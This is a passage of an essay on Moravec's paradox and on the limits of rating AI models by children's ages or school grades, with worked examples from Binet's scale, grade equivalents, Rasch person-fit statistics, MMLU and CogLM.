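Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that his checkers program needed only eight to ten hours of practice to play better than he did. Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, was beating amateurs in tournaments by 1967. Machines took another 35 years after Samuel's report to win the world title in checkers, and another 30 after Mac Hack to beat the world champion in chess. In mathematics, they went from the average student's exam score to the Riemann hypothesis in three years.

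The dates given for machines matching human vision rest on narrow tests. The human score for recognising objects comes mainly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog. With five guesses per photograph, he missed 5.1%. A Google network missed 6.7% in 2014, and a Microsoft one missed 4.9% early in 2015. A toddler who knows what a chair is will usually recognise one lying on its side, but the accuracy of leading systems fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet, a 2019 collection of photographs showing household objects at odd angles and in odd places.

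The date when machines matched people at transcribing speech also depends on the standard used. Microsoft's 2016 system got 5.9% of words wrong on recorded phone calls, the same as professional transcribers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Anyone who requires a machine to understand most speakers would choose a date later than 2016.

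The date when machines matched people at conversation depends most on the test used. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges in London that it was human. Its makers took their pass mark from Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that machines would one day fool judges 30% of the time after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a harder test in 2025, in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't.

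Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accepts that machines can now pass Turing's test. Rapaport (2026) notes that some people still deny this, and thinks the question matters less than whether people treat the machines as intelligent.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed Winograd schemas in 2012 as a better test than chatting, because a program can't evade the question by changing the subject. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," most people see at once that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the solver seems to need to know something about objects and containers.

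The best program at the first contest, in 2016, got 58% right, not far above guessing. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model on about 40,000 similar puzzles, and it scored 90% on the original set, on which people average about 92%.

Sakaguchi's group also showed why a model's success might not reflect common sense. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the word "predators" is associated with lions in ordinary text, so a model can get the answer from that association alone. When the researchers filtered out puzzles with such giveaways, the same kind of model scored 79%, compared with 94% for people. Levesque's co-authors later accepted that models had beaten the challenge, but not that they had acquired common sense.

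### The two orders compared

The ten skills form 45 pairs. Machines reached the skill that people learn earlier first in 33 of them, and second in 12, so Kendall's tau for the two orders is

τ = (33 − 12) / 45 ≈ 0.47.

Eight of the 12 reversed pairs involve checkers or chess. Without those games, tau rises to about 0.71. So since 2012, machines have reached these skills in roughly the same order as children, which contradicts the strong version of the paradox.

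But all ten are skills a machine can show by producing words, labels or moves. Children can tidy up toys at about three, and robots can't yet do it reliably in an unfamiliar home. Adding that one physical skill lowers tau to 0.27, and a few more like it would make tau negative. The result depends on choosing famous milestones, which is the selection effect Narayanan criticizes.

### Conversation before research mathematics

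In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions partly drafted by GPT-5.5 Pro, Gwern (2026) asks whether language models confirm the paradox or violate Moravec's expectations, since they can code and pass exams but robots still have trouble with everyday physical work.

Language models have arguably broken the order Moravec predicted. He placed social interaction among the skills that machines would acquire last, alongside hand-eye coordination, yet chatbots were holding fluent conversations years before any machine proved a famous conjecture. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave at 77, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on his schedule but was surprised that neural networks passed the Turing test. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. He had seen copying the brain's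 wiring without understanding it as a cargo cult, like building a bamboo control tower and waiting for planes.

However, this argument compares an ordinary skill with an extraordinary one. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, but nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in the 167 years since Bernhard Riemann stated it. Machines could do ordinary mathematics before they could hold an ordinary conversation. A program solved college calculus problems in 1961, and language models beat the average student on the SAT two years before GPT-4.5 passed for human in conversation.

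The timing is closer when AI is compared with experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI had out-argued debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. That was about a year after AI's first gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad and five months before the Riemann proof. Language models have therefore shortened the delay between reasoning and conversation from decades to a year or two, but they have not clearly reversed the order.

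### Proofs before housework

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two months earlier, Figure's humanoid robots had completed 56% of their attempts at three simple chores in homes that were new to them.

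People who build or study robots see the same contrast. Kai Olav Ellefsen, a roboticist at the University of Oslo, says in Digi.no's *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter* (2026) that chatbots can solve difficult exam questions while robots have trouble with tasks that take no intelligence. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* mentions untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Newman observes that nearly all visible progress in AI has been in work done inside a computer, and that the public has no robot to try as it tried ChatGPT. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, expects deployed robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

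Moravec told an interviewer that his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s.

All this supports the weak version of the paradox, but not the forecast Moravec built on it, that robots would repeat the course of evolution from a reptile's abilities to human reasoning. If they had, a machine that could do research mathematics would already have an animal's skill at moving about and handling things. Moravec was right that perception and movement would be hard for machines, but systems without bodies learned mathematical reasoning before robots had mastered either.

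### The sudden advance in vision

Narayanan makes a more basic objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, arguing that the paradox cannot predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. His best example is vision, which researchers used to cite as a standard case of the paradox but no longer do.

The change came in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

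Anyone who had extended the trend from 2010 and 2011, a gain of 2.4 points a year, would have expected machines to reach Karpathy's 5.1% after

(25.8 − 5.1) / 2.4 ≈ 8.6 years,

or in about 2020. Microsoft's network got there early in 2015.

Narayanan concludes that the paradox offers "false comfort" about robots. People worry that breakthroughs in reasoning will take jobs, but assume that robotics will improve slowly because it is hard. In 2011 they could have assumed the same about computer vision. Yet the scientific ideas behind the 2012 vision network largely existed before *Mind Children* came out, so vision was less difficult than it looked. Nobody can rule out that what robot hands still need also exists already.

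The example of machine vision counts less against Moravec than against people who use the paradox as a slogan. Moravec thought vision was hard chiefly because it takes a great deal of computing, which graphics cards later supplied. But someone who relied only on the order in which children learn would have expected machines to write school essays before they could see well, and machines could see well first.

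Narayanan argues that governments and companies should prepare for technologies that already exist rather than forecast breakthroughs, because even breakthroughs spread slowly. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam with electricity, and Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. This advice suits robots, which somebody has to build and install, better than it suits software. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, because they needed only a browser.

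### Reasoning without fixed rules

Narayanan also argues that reasoning was easy for machines only in closed domains such as chess. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, then disappointed the hospitals that tried it as an adviser on cancer. Narayanan writes that replacing human expertise in open-ended domains such as law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved". He suspects that the limits have little to do with biology. In medicine, for example, the available medical knowledge limits AI's reasoning just as it limits doctors' reasoning.

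The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because mathematics has complete rules and a computer can check the result. Other results from 2026 are more informative:

| Work | Result | How anyone can tell whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | Clients' standard met on 41% by the best model, up from 2.5% a year earlier | People compare it with a professional's work |
| Forecasting world events | Statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professionals | The event happens or doesn't |
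| Reducing known faults in small AI models | Best methods better than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers | A test measures each fault |
| Judging which research proposal is better | 60% agreement with experts, against an estimated 77% for people | Only expert opinion |

The freelance figures come from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The forecasting tie comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026). The work on faults comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), and the comparison of proposals comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026).

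Freelance work and forecasting are open-ended by ordinary standards, so Narayanan's claim is now too strong. Models do well where somebody can define success in advance, even if there are many ways to reach it. Judging proposals is different. The test had 92 pairs, and random guessing would match the experts' choices on 60% or more of them about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang reran it in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. This pattern fits Narayanan's point about the lack of quick feedback in law better than it fits a division between closed and open domains. However, none of the four results concerns law, and beating a debate champion doesn't show that an argument is legally sound.

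Narayanan points out that, if the paradox were a reliable guide, machines would automate scientific research before they learned to fold clothes. By late 2026 they had partly done both. Robots had folded 200,000 towels for paying customers, but in unfamiliar homes robots still failed in more than a third of their attempts to fold four towels.

### Uneven abilities

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a single order of difficulty exists for AI. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this fails for language models. Someone who can do olympiad mathematics can certainly do a primary school sum. But when Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, models did much worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday,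 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185.

Mitchell's point counts against both the strong version of the paradox and its opposite, since both assume that difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines, either directly or inversely. It also casts doubt on the dates in the first table. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that its training data included the earlier problems. Some exam scores from 2023 may have benefited in the same way.

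Tenenbaum gives starker examples. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest, yet couldn't play tic-tac-toe properly. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Contests for young children tend to rely on pictures, which may explain part of the gap.

Tenenbaum attributes this unevenness to "scaling up" a system that starts with only a way of learning patterns. He favours "growing up", in which a system starts with the ability to model the world, as he believes babies do, and acquires language afterwards. One of his group's older programs judges whether a tower of blocks will fall. It builds a rough three-dimensional copy of the scene and runs a simple physics simulator on it many times, varying the blocks' positions slightly because people don't see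 positions exactly. If the tower falls in 30 of 40 runs, the program puts the chance of a fall at 75%. Its judgements came close to people's without any training on whether towers fell.

In newer work, a language model translates a description such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into code for the simulator, which then does the reasoning. A later prototype writes its own small program for each problem. Given the results of several canoe races, for instance, it estimates how strong each racer is, and it can take into account that one of them hardly slept.

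These systems are much smaller than commercial models and their reasoning steps can be inspected, but the evidence so far comes from a few narrow topics. Tenenbaum concedes that scientists have written at least part of the world model in each domain where the approach predicts people's judgements well. He also calls scaling a bet worth making for anyone with a trillion dollars. The systems that have since proved the Riemann hypothesis and matched professional forecasters came from scaling.

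### What children do

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that ranking machines and children on one scale overlooks a difference in kind between them. On the podcast Mindscape, she explains that children explore, whereas adults exploit what they think they know. In her experiments, four-year-olds work out which blocks make a machine light up by trying combinations. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, she contrasts the creative four-year-old with the predictable AI.

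Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, tells the stories of the golem, a clay creature that comes to life and escapes control, and stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones and villagers improve it by adding ingredients. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she thinks the golem is the wrong story for current AI systems. In Gopnik's version of stone soup, the villagers are the millions of people who wrote the text that models learn from and the workers who rate their answers. On this view, a language model that passes a law exam is more like a very good library than a student.

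Her group tested the difference in 2023. Children asked to draw a circle without a compass tended to choose a round-bottomed teapot over a ruler, although rulers and compasses usually go together. The language models of the time were good at identifying which objects go together but worse than children at choosing the useful one.

Part of this contrast has since faded. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't tell players the rules, so players have to explore, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level. But the games' designers chose what there was to discover and what counted as winning. A three-year-old who empties a kitchen cupboard has set her own problem, and none of these tests measures the ability to do that.

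### Talking about a skill

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Someone can know every rule of swimming and still be unable to swim. But some tasks, such as proving a theorem, comforting a friend or explaining a contract, can be done entirely in words. A model whose words are good enough has done the task itself.

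A language model can solve the trophy and suitcase puzzle by saying that the trophy is too big, and it may even give good advice on packing. But to get the trophy into the suitcase, a robot also has to find it on a cluttered bed, turn it so that the handles clear the rim, and stop when the lid meets resistance. In Physical Intelligence's household tests, the model without earlier robot training got only 9% of the way through such tasks.

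*The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer whom people often cite as proof that language is enough. Thorbecke grants that language models know more about the physical world than critics expected. But Keller understood the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one hand while water ran over the other, so language gave her a name for something she could already feel.

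Tenenbaum makes a related distinction between formal competence, which is command of the rules of a language, and functional competence, which is using language together with reasoning, physical sense and an understanding of people. Language models gained formal competence years ago and now have much of functional competence, at least where they can show it in words. The Winograd result is therefore good evidence that machines can answer everyday questions about objects, but it gives very little evidence about whether they can handle objects, which was the subject of Moravec's claim about one-year-olds.

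## Age and grade scales and the assumption that skills build in one order

A label such as "high-school level" places a machine on a scale that psychologists and test publishers built for children. The scale summarizes many answers as one age or grade, which is informative only if test-takers acquire skills in roughly the same order. Children do so up to a point, but machines have mastered some skills that children learn late before some that children learn early, so an age or grade may provide very little information about them.

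### Mental age

In 1904 the Paris authorities wanted to identify schoolchildren who needed special classes, but examiners had no agreed way to do so. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon collected short tests and recorded the age at which children could pass each one. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1915), the English edition of their 1911 manual, gives about five tests for each age. Three-year-olds are asked to point to their nose, eyes and mouth, seven-year-olds to name four colours, and fifteen-year-olds to repeat seven digits and find three rhymes for a word.

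An age scale places each test at the age when most children pass it. Binet and Simon listed the test of putting three given words into one sentence under age twelve because all the twelve-year-olds they examined could do it, but barely a third of the ten-year-olds could.

A child's mental age starts from the age at which the child passes every test. The examiner then adds one year for every five tests the child passes at higher ages. In one of the manual's examples, a child passes everything for age four and some of the later tests:

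| Tests for age | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, out of five | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The 15 extra passes add three years, so the child has a mental age of seven. But the child passed only six of the 15 tests for ages five to seven and nine of the 15 for ages eight to ten. A child who passed every test up to age seven and none beyond would get the same score.

Binet and Simon looked for an order of tests in which each child would pass every test up to some limit and fail every test after it, and concluded that none existed. One child did well on test A and badly on test B, and another of the same age did the opposite. They warned that a different scoring rule would have given noticeably different ages.

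Some abilities hardly change with age. Binet and Simon found that six-year-olds could repeat sentences of about 20 syllables on average, and children of nine and ten about 21. If they had converted syllables into years, one more syllable would have added about four years to a child's measured age. In an earlier study, printed in *Development of Intelligence*, some eleven-year-olds compared the lengths of lines better than some intelligent adults. An age scale needs skills that improve steadily throughout childhood, so its makers have to leave out the others.

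The manual's appendix adds tests for one- and two-year-olds. The child follows a lighted match with the eyes, grasps a wooden block, chooses chocolate over a piece of wood, and unwraps the chocolate before eating it. These are close to the skills of Moravec's one-year-old. A chatbot has no hand to grasp the block, but none of the five tests for age fifteen needs a body. The test-taker repeats digits, finds rhymes, repeats a long sentence, interprets a picture and solves a short puzzle. Read literally, Binet and Simon's rule would give a chatbot that passed all five a mental age of at least fifteen. The rule works for children because a child who passes the tests for age fifteen can almost certainly do what a toddler does.

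### Grade equivalents

American schools often report a grade-equivalent score, which is the school grade whose typical pupil gets the same result. Central Rivers AEA (2017), an education agency in Iowa, explains that the median score of seventh-graders tested in spring becomes a grade equivalent of 7.8, and the median for eighth-graders becomes 8.8.

A fourth-grader can score 6.3 without being able to do sixth-grade work. The fourth-grade test contains no sixth-grade material, and the pupil has probably never studied any. The score shows that the pupil is very good at fourth-grade work. SUNY Cortland gives the example of a sixth-grader who scores 9.3 but probably still knows less than a ninth-grader. In 1981 the International Reading Association urged testers to abandon these scores, according to MetaMetrics, which sells a rival scale.

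A grade equivalent also treats every school year as the same amount of progress. Riverside Insights' *Web Reporting Score Interpretation Guide* (2013) reports median results on another scale that does not force the years to be equal. The median rises 20 points between kindergarten and first grade, from 130 to 150, but only five between eleventh and twelfth grade, from 275 to 280. A small change in performance near the end of school can therefore raise a student's grade equivalent by a full year.

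*Validity Issues Involved in Cross-Grade Statements About NAEP Results* (Thissen, 2012) describes how analysts of the US national reading tests in the 1980s turned a change of about 3 percent in 17-year-olds' chance of answering a question correctly into a drop of "a full grade level". They had divided the gap between 13- and 17-year-olds by four to estimate one grade level.

Thissen thinks that researchers could measure one year's progress by giving the same test to neighbouring grades, but advises against comparing groups four years apart. He cites the testing expert Wendy Yen, who compared a scale that spans many grades to a folding ruler. Each section is straight, but the ruler bends at the hinges, because reading and mathematics do not involve the same mix of skills in grade 12 as in grade 4.

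"At grade level" has two meanings. Teachers usually mean that a pupil can keep up with the class. Echternacht (1989) points out in *Interpreting Test Scores for Compensatory Education Students* that in testing it means the 50th percentile, so about half of all pupils fall below grade level by definition. The standard also varies by state. Reinking and Smagorinsky write in an opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that a pupil at fourth-grade level in one state may test at third or fifth in another.

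These warnings all concern children who attend broadly similar schools and study subjects in a similar order. A language model has not gone through those grades, so comparing it with a pupil requires more evidence than comparing two pupils.

### When one score reveals the whole pattern

A single number would fully describe a test-taker's results if the test formed a cumulative scale, on which anyone who passes a harder item also passes all the easier ones. Louis Guttman, an American sociologist, worked out the theory of such scales in the 1940s. Questions about whether someone is taller than 160, 170 or 180 centimetres form such a scale. Anyone taller than 180 is also taller than 170 and 160, so the number of "yes" answers shows which questions got a "yes".

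Children's skills build in one order only approximately. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that children learn at about seven or eight that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage leaves the same amount of clay. They usually take until nine or ten to accept that the weight is unchanged, and until eleven or twelve for the volume. The reasoning seems to be the same each time, but children apply it to one property years before another. Piaget called this uneven timing *décalage*, or "time lag". Because of it, a child can be at different stages in different tasks.

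Children still depart from the order much less than a machine can. Suppose a test has five tasks, ordered by the age at which people learn them, and a nine-year-old passes the first three while a vision-language model connected to a clumsy robot passes the last three.

| Task | Rough age | Child | Model | Pattern implied by a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a toy | 5 months | Pass | Fail | Pass |
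| Walking across a room | 1 year | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Naming everyday objects | 2 years | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Long division | 11 years | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Algebra | 13 years | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The child and the model both score 3 on the five tasks. The child matches the pattern implied by that score on all five, while the model matches it on only one, the fewest possible with a score of 3. Someone told that the model was "at the level of a nine-year-old" would wrongly expect it to pick up toys and walk, and would not expect it to do algebra.

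### How unlikely the model's pattern is

Real tests allow for lapses and lucky guesses, so a few answers out of order do no harm. The Rasch model, which Li, Chen and colleagues used to rank exam questions, makes this precise. Its formula is equivalent to

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)),

where θ is a person's ability and b an item's difficulty. If answers are independent, the chance of a whole pattern is the product of the chances for the separate items. For a person who passes r items, this is

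e^(rθ − B) / [(1 + e^(θ − b₁)) × … × (1 + e^(θ − b₅))],

where B is the sum of the difficulties of the items the person passed.

Let the five tasks have difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The child passed the three easiest, so B is −3. The model passed the three hardest, so B is 3. Both have r = 3 and the same denominator, so the child's pattern is more likely by a factor of

e^(3θ + 3) / e^(3θ − 3) = e⁶ ≈ 403.

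Ability (θ) cancels out, so the child's pattern is about 400 times as likely as the model's at any value of θ. Among people who score 3 on this test, the formula predicts that 56% would have the child's pattern and one in 720 would have the model's.

The best estimate of ability for anyone who scores 3 is about 0.59. A person with that ability would pick up the toy 93% of the time and walk across the room 83% of the time, but the model did neither. Test designers check for such cases with person-fit statistics. A common one is the average across items of (x − P)² / [P(1 − P)], where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Values near 1 are normal. The child gets 0.35, which means the child's results follow the expected order a little too closely, and the model gets 4.9. Five items are too few for a diagnosis, but on a longer test a value like the model's would lead an examiner to suspect cheating,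 a misunderstanding, or a test-taker the test wasn't designed for.

On a Rasch scale, a total score is enough to describe a person's performance only when their answers fit the scale's formula. The model's answers do not fit it, so we can learn hardly anything from its total score about which tasks it can do.

Researchers can fix this by estimating item difficulties from machines' results, as Li and colleagues did. A total score on such a scale can rank models sensibly, but it no longer corresponds to any child's age or grade.

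### School levels in MMLU

The best-known exam to use school levels for AI is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many labeled by level, such as "elementary mathematics", "high school biology", "college medicine" and "professional law". The level mostly reflects where the questions came from. The high school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit, so the "high school" label partly reflects a college standard.

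GPT-3, the largest language model that Hendrycks's group tested, did not follow the levels:

| Subject | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|
| College medicine | 47.4% |
| College mathematics | 35.0% |
| Elementary mathematics | 29.9% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The five-point gap between college and elementary mathematics is weak evidence. It could easily be chance, since the college test has only 100 questions, and both scores are close to what guessing would produce. The 17-point gap between college medicine and elementary mathematics is too large to be chance. Medicine questions often ask for facts that a model can learn from text, whereas the elementary mathematics questions require several steps of arithmetic. Students normally have to master that arithmetic long before medical school.

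Later models closed this gap. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MMLU overall in 2024, and other leading models have done so since. A 2024 audit led by Aryo Gema estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores in the nineties are near the highest a correct model could get. The levels cannot separate the models of 2026, because these models answer nearly every question correctly, from elementary to professional.

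A perfect score would rule out a scrambled pattern of right and wrong answers only within that exam. It wouldn't show that a model has the skills people learn before school, because the exam doesn't test them. Even in school subjects, a model can do better on material meant for older students. GPT-5.2, for example, did better on a mathematics contest for high-school students than on one for young children.

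### From preschooler to PhD

AI companies and their staff often use school levels without naming a test. Three people who worked at OpenAI placed the company's models as follows:

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, 2024 | – | Toddler | Smart high-schooler | – |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former researcher, 2024 | Preschooler | Elementary schooler | Smart high-schooler | – |
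| Sam Altman, chief executive, 2025 | – | High-school student | College student | PhD-level expert |

GPT-3 is a toddler in one row and a high-school student in another. All three speakers agree that each model was better than the one before, and that is probably all they meant. Either label can be defended by choosing the right skill. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs, as a high-school student can, and got most two-digit multiplications wrong, as a young child would. But toddlers can't write paragraphs, and they can see a toy and pick it up, which GPT-3 could not do.

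Murati was more careful about the next step, predicting PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks". That limit matters because people take "PhD" to mean much more than knowledge of a subject. An employer who hires someone with a doctorate assumes the person can also count the chairs in a meeting room, notice a mistake in the instructions and carry a box upstairs.

By late 2026 the label "PhD-level" was too low for some AI skills and too high for others. Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians with doctorates had been attempting for more than a century. OpenAI's Astra failed most of the tasks in a test of robot control. Calling either system "PhD-level" or "beyond PhD-level" would describe its mathematics or science but give a poor idea of how useful it would be for physical work in a kitchen.

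### A model aged twenty

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula to convert a model's answers into an age in years. The benchmark has 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities from Piaget's theory, which divides childhood into four stages. A question for the first stage asks whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth. One for the last stage asks the reader to put several activities in an order that obeys a set of rules.

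The researchers gave a shorter version to people aged 6 to 20 and kept 141 questionnaires, after discarding those that people had finished in under ten minutes. They corrected the scores for guessing. With k options, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(k − 1), so random answers average zero. Then they fitted a formula that predicts age from the four stage scores. It gave these ages:

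| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 74% | 72% | 59% | 25% | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 88% | 64% | 28% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 83% | 73% | 20.0 |
| Adults | 99% | 90% | 94% | 93% | 21.5 |

The models did worse at each later stage, as children do. This is evidence against a reversed order, at least for written questions. In CoreCognition, by contrast, models did worse on the early abilities when they had to judge pictures.

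However, Wang and colleagues left out reflexes and infants' senses and movements, because most language models work only with text. Moravec's claim depends on those abilities. The question about the covered ball doesn't test them, because a baby shows that it knows where the ball is by pulling off the cloth, while a model has to understand a sentence about a ball, which no baby can do.

The formula also lets a high score at one stage make up for a low one at another. Wang and colleagues give the weights of the four stages as 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. With S₁ to S₄ for the stage scores in percent, the published ages fit

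age ≈ 3.7 + 0.0256 × (S₁ + 2.6 S₂ + 1.4 S₃ + 2.5 S₄)

to within about a tenth of a year. Imagine a system that guesses on every question about infant abilities, so that S₁ is 0, and answers everything else perfectly. Its age would be

3.7 + 0.0256 × (260 + 140 + 250) ≈ 20.3 years,

slightly older than GPT-4. No human being of 20 lacks the abilities of a two-year-old, so the formula never had to deal with such a case. It predicted the ages of the people held back for checking very well, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But there were only about 28 of them, and a formula that works for people need not work for anything else.

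The same formula converts a perfect score to an age of 22.9 years, so a 2026 model's CogLM age can be at most three years above GPT-4's, however much better the model is. Claims that a model has a nine-year-old's theory of mind rest on a similar conversion of a score into an age.

In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026) also applied adult stages to language models, using the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of how adults make sense of their experience. They had models complete 20 short passages about situations such as a loss or a success, then rated the results by stage. Larger and newer models tended to produce text at higher stages.

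They sensibly insist that a stage describes a response, not the person or model that gave it, and their experiment shows why. They instructed one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer as 23 different people at stages from 2 to 5. Human raters who did not know the intended stages placed all 46 sampled sets of answers within half a stage of the target. A language model can write text typical of several stages on request, though a person cannot move between stages that way.

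### What a level can still convey

A school level can describe a text well enough. An explanation at a fourth-grade reading level should use words and sentences that are easy for a fourth-grader, whatever else the writer can do. A level can also identify a set of questions, as in "this model answers 95% of the questions in a high-school biology exam". In both cases the level describes the material, and schools have defined what a grade means for material.

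Comparisons over time are also fairly safe if they stay on one test. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on CogLM, whether or not the ages assigned to them are valid. The 3.9-year difference between those ages adds only the suggestion that the models are developing as children do.

Age and grade levels mislead when readers use them to predict performance on tasks outside the test. A list of separate scores is more useful for that purpose. On CogLM, GPT-4 scored 99.4% on deduction but 59.4% on planning, where adults scored 95.6%. Anyone deciding whether to let GPT-4 organise a project would learn more from those scores than from an age rating of 20. Separate scores for the models in LEVANTE-bench would likewise show perfect scores in mathematics and guesswork on rotated shapes.

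A profile still depends on how broadly its makers define each ability, and a score for "planning" may not carry over to a different kind of plan. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by describing the tasks as well as the models. They rated questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. From a model's successes and failures, they estimated the level of each demand it could meet, then used those estimates to predict how it would do on new questions. A task that requires little knowledge but precise attention to a picture gets a separate rating for each, whereas a grade level would combine them into one.

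### Difficulty without a human yardstick

Age scales, grade levels and working times all measure difficulty by how people perform, so they can't rate a question that no one can answer. The Rasch model also can't assign a finite difficulty to a question that every test-taker has failed.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, defines difficulty by the amount of searching that a problem requires. The test-taker sees the start of a sequence and has to continue it. Behind each sequence is a rule in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of finding it is

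Kt = min over p of [c(p) + log₂ τ(p)],

where p is any description that produces the right continuation, c(p) is the length of that description in bits, and τ(p) is the number of tokens a language model needs to carry it out. Both the length and the running time depend on a fixed reference model. A word to which that model gives a probability of one in eight costs three bits, so a description that it would expect after seeing the sequence is cheap and a surprising one is expensive.

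Suppose the description with the lowest difficulty is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 tokens to carry out. Its difficulty is 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. Each added bit doubles the amount of search, so a ten-bit difference means about a thousand times more search anywhere on the scale, while a difference of one school year has no such fixed meaning.

The sequence must also have only one reasonable continuation. After *a, b, b, c, c*, the next letter could be *c*, if each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, or *d*, if every letter after the first appears twice. Neither rule is much simpler than the other, so the method would reject this sequence or show more letters.

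Because the examiner starts from the rule, a modest model can set and check questions that much stronger models can't answer. Hernández-Orallo used a model with 14 billion parameters as the examiner and gave its questions to 12 models. The more bits a question had, the worse the models did, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Even for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the examiner could still verify harder questions over a range of about 190 bits.

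This scale still depends on people, even though no one has to attempt the questions, because the reference model learned from human writing. A rule about Mediterranean countries, for example, adds little difficulty because people often write about them. Hernández-Orallo regards this as an advantage over his earlier tests, which used no knowledge of the world. A different reference model would give somewhat different difficulties.

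The method also applies only to problems of finding a hidden rule. It can rank the difficulty of two number sequences that no human has solved, but it can't give a difficulty in bits for picking up a cup, so it can't show whether that is harder than algebra.

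## Claims that language models have a child's theory of mind at a given age

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that a language model did as well as nine-year-olds at theory of mind, or reasoning about other people's minds. In the version of the study that a journal published in October 2024, the same model scored below the average three-year-old. Between the two versions, Kosinski had rewritten some of the test stories, added questions and compared the model with a different set of children's results.

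### The two false-belief tasks

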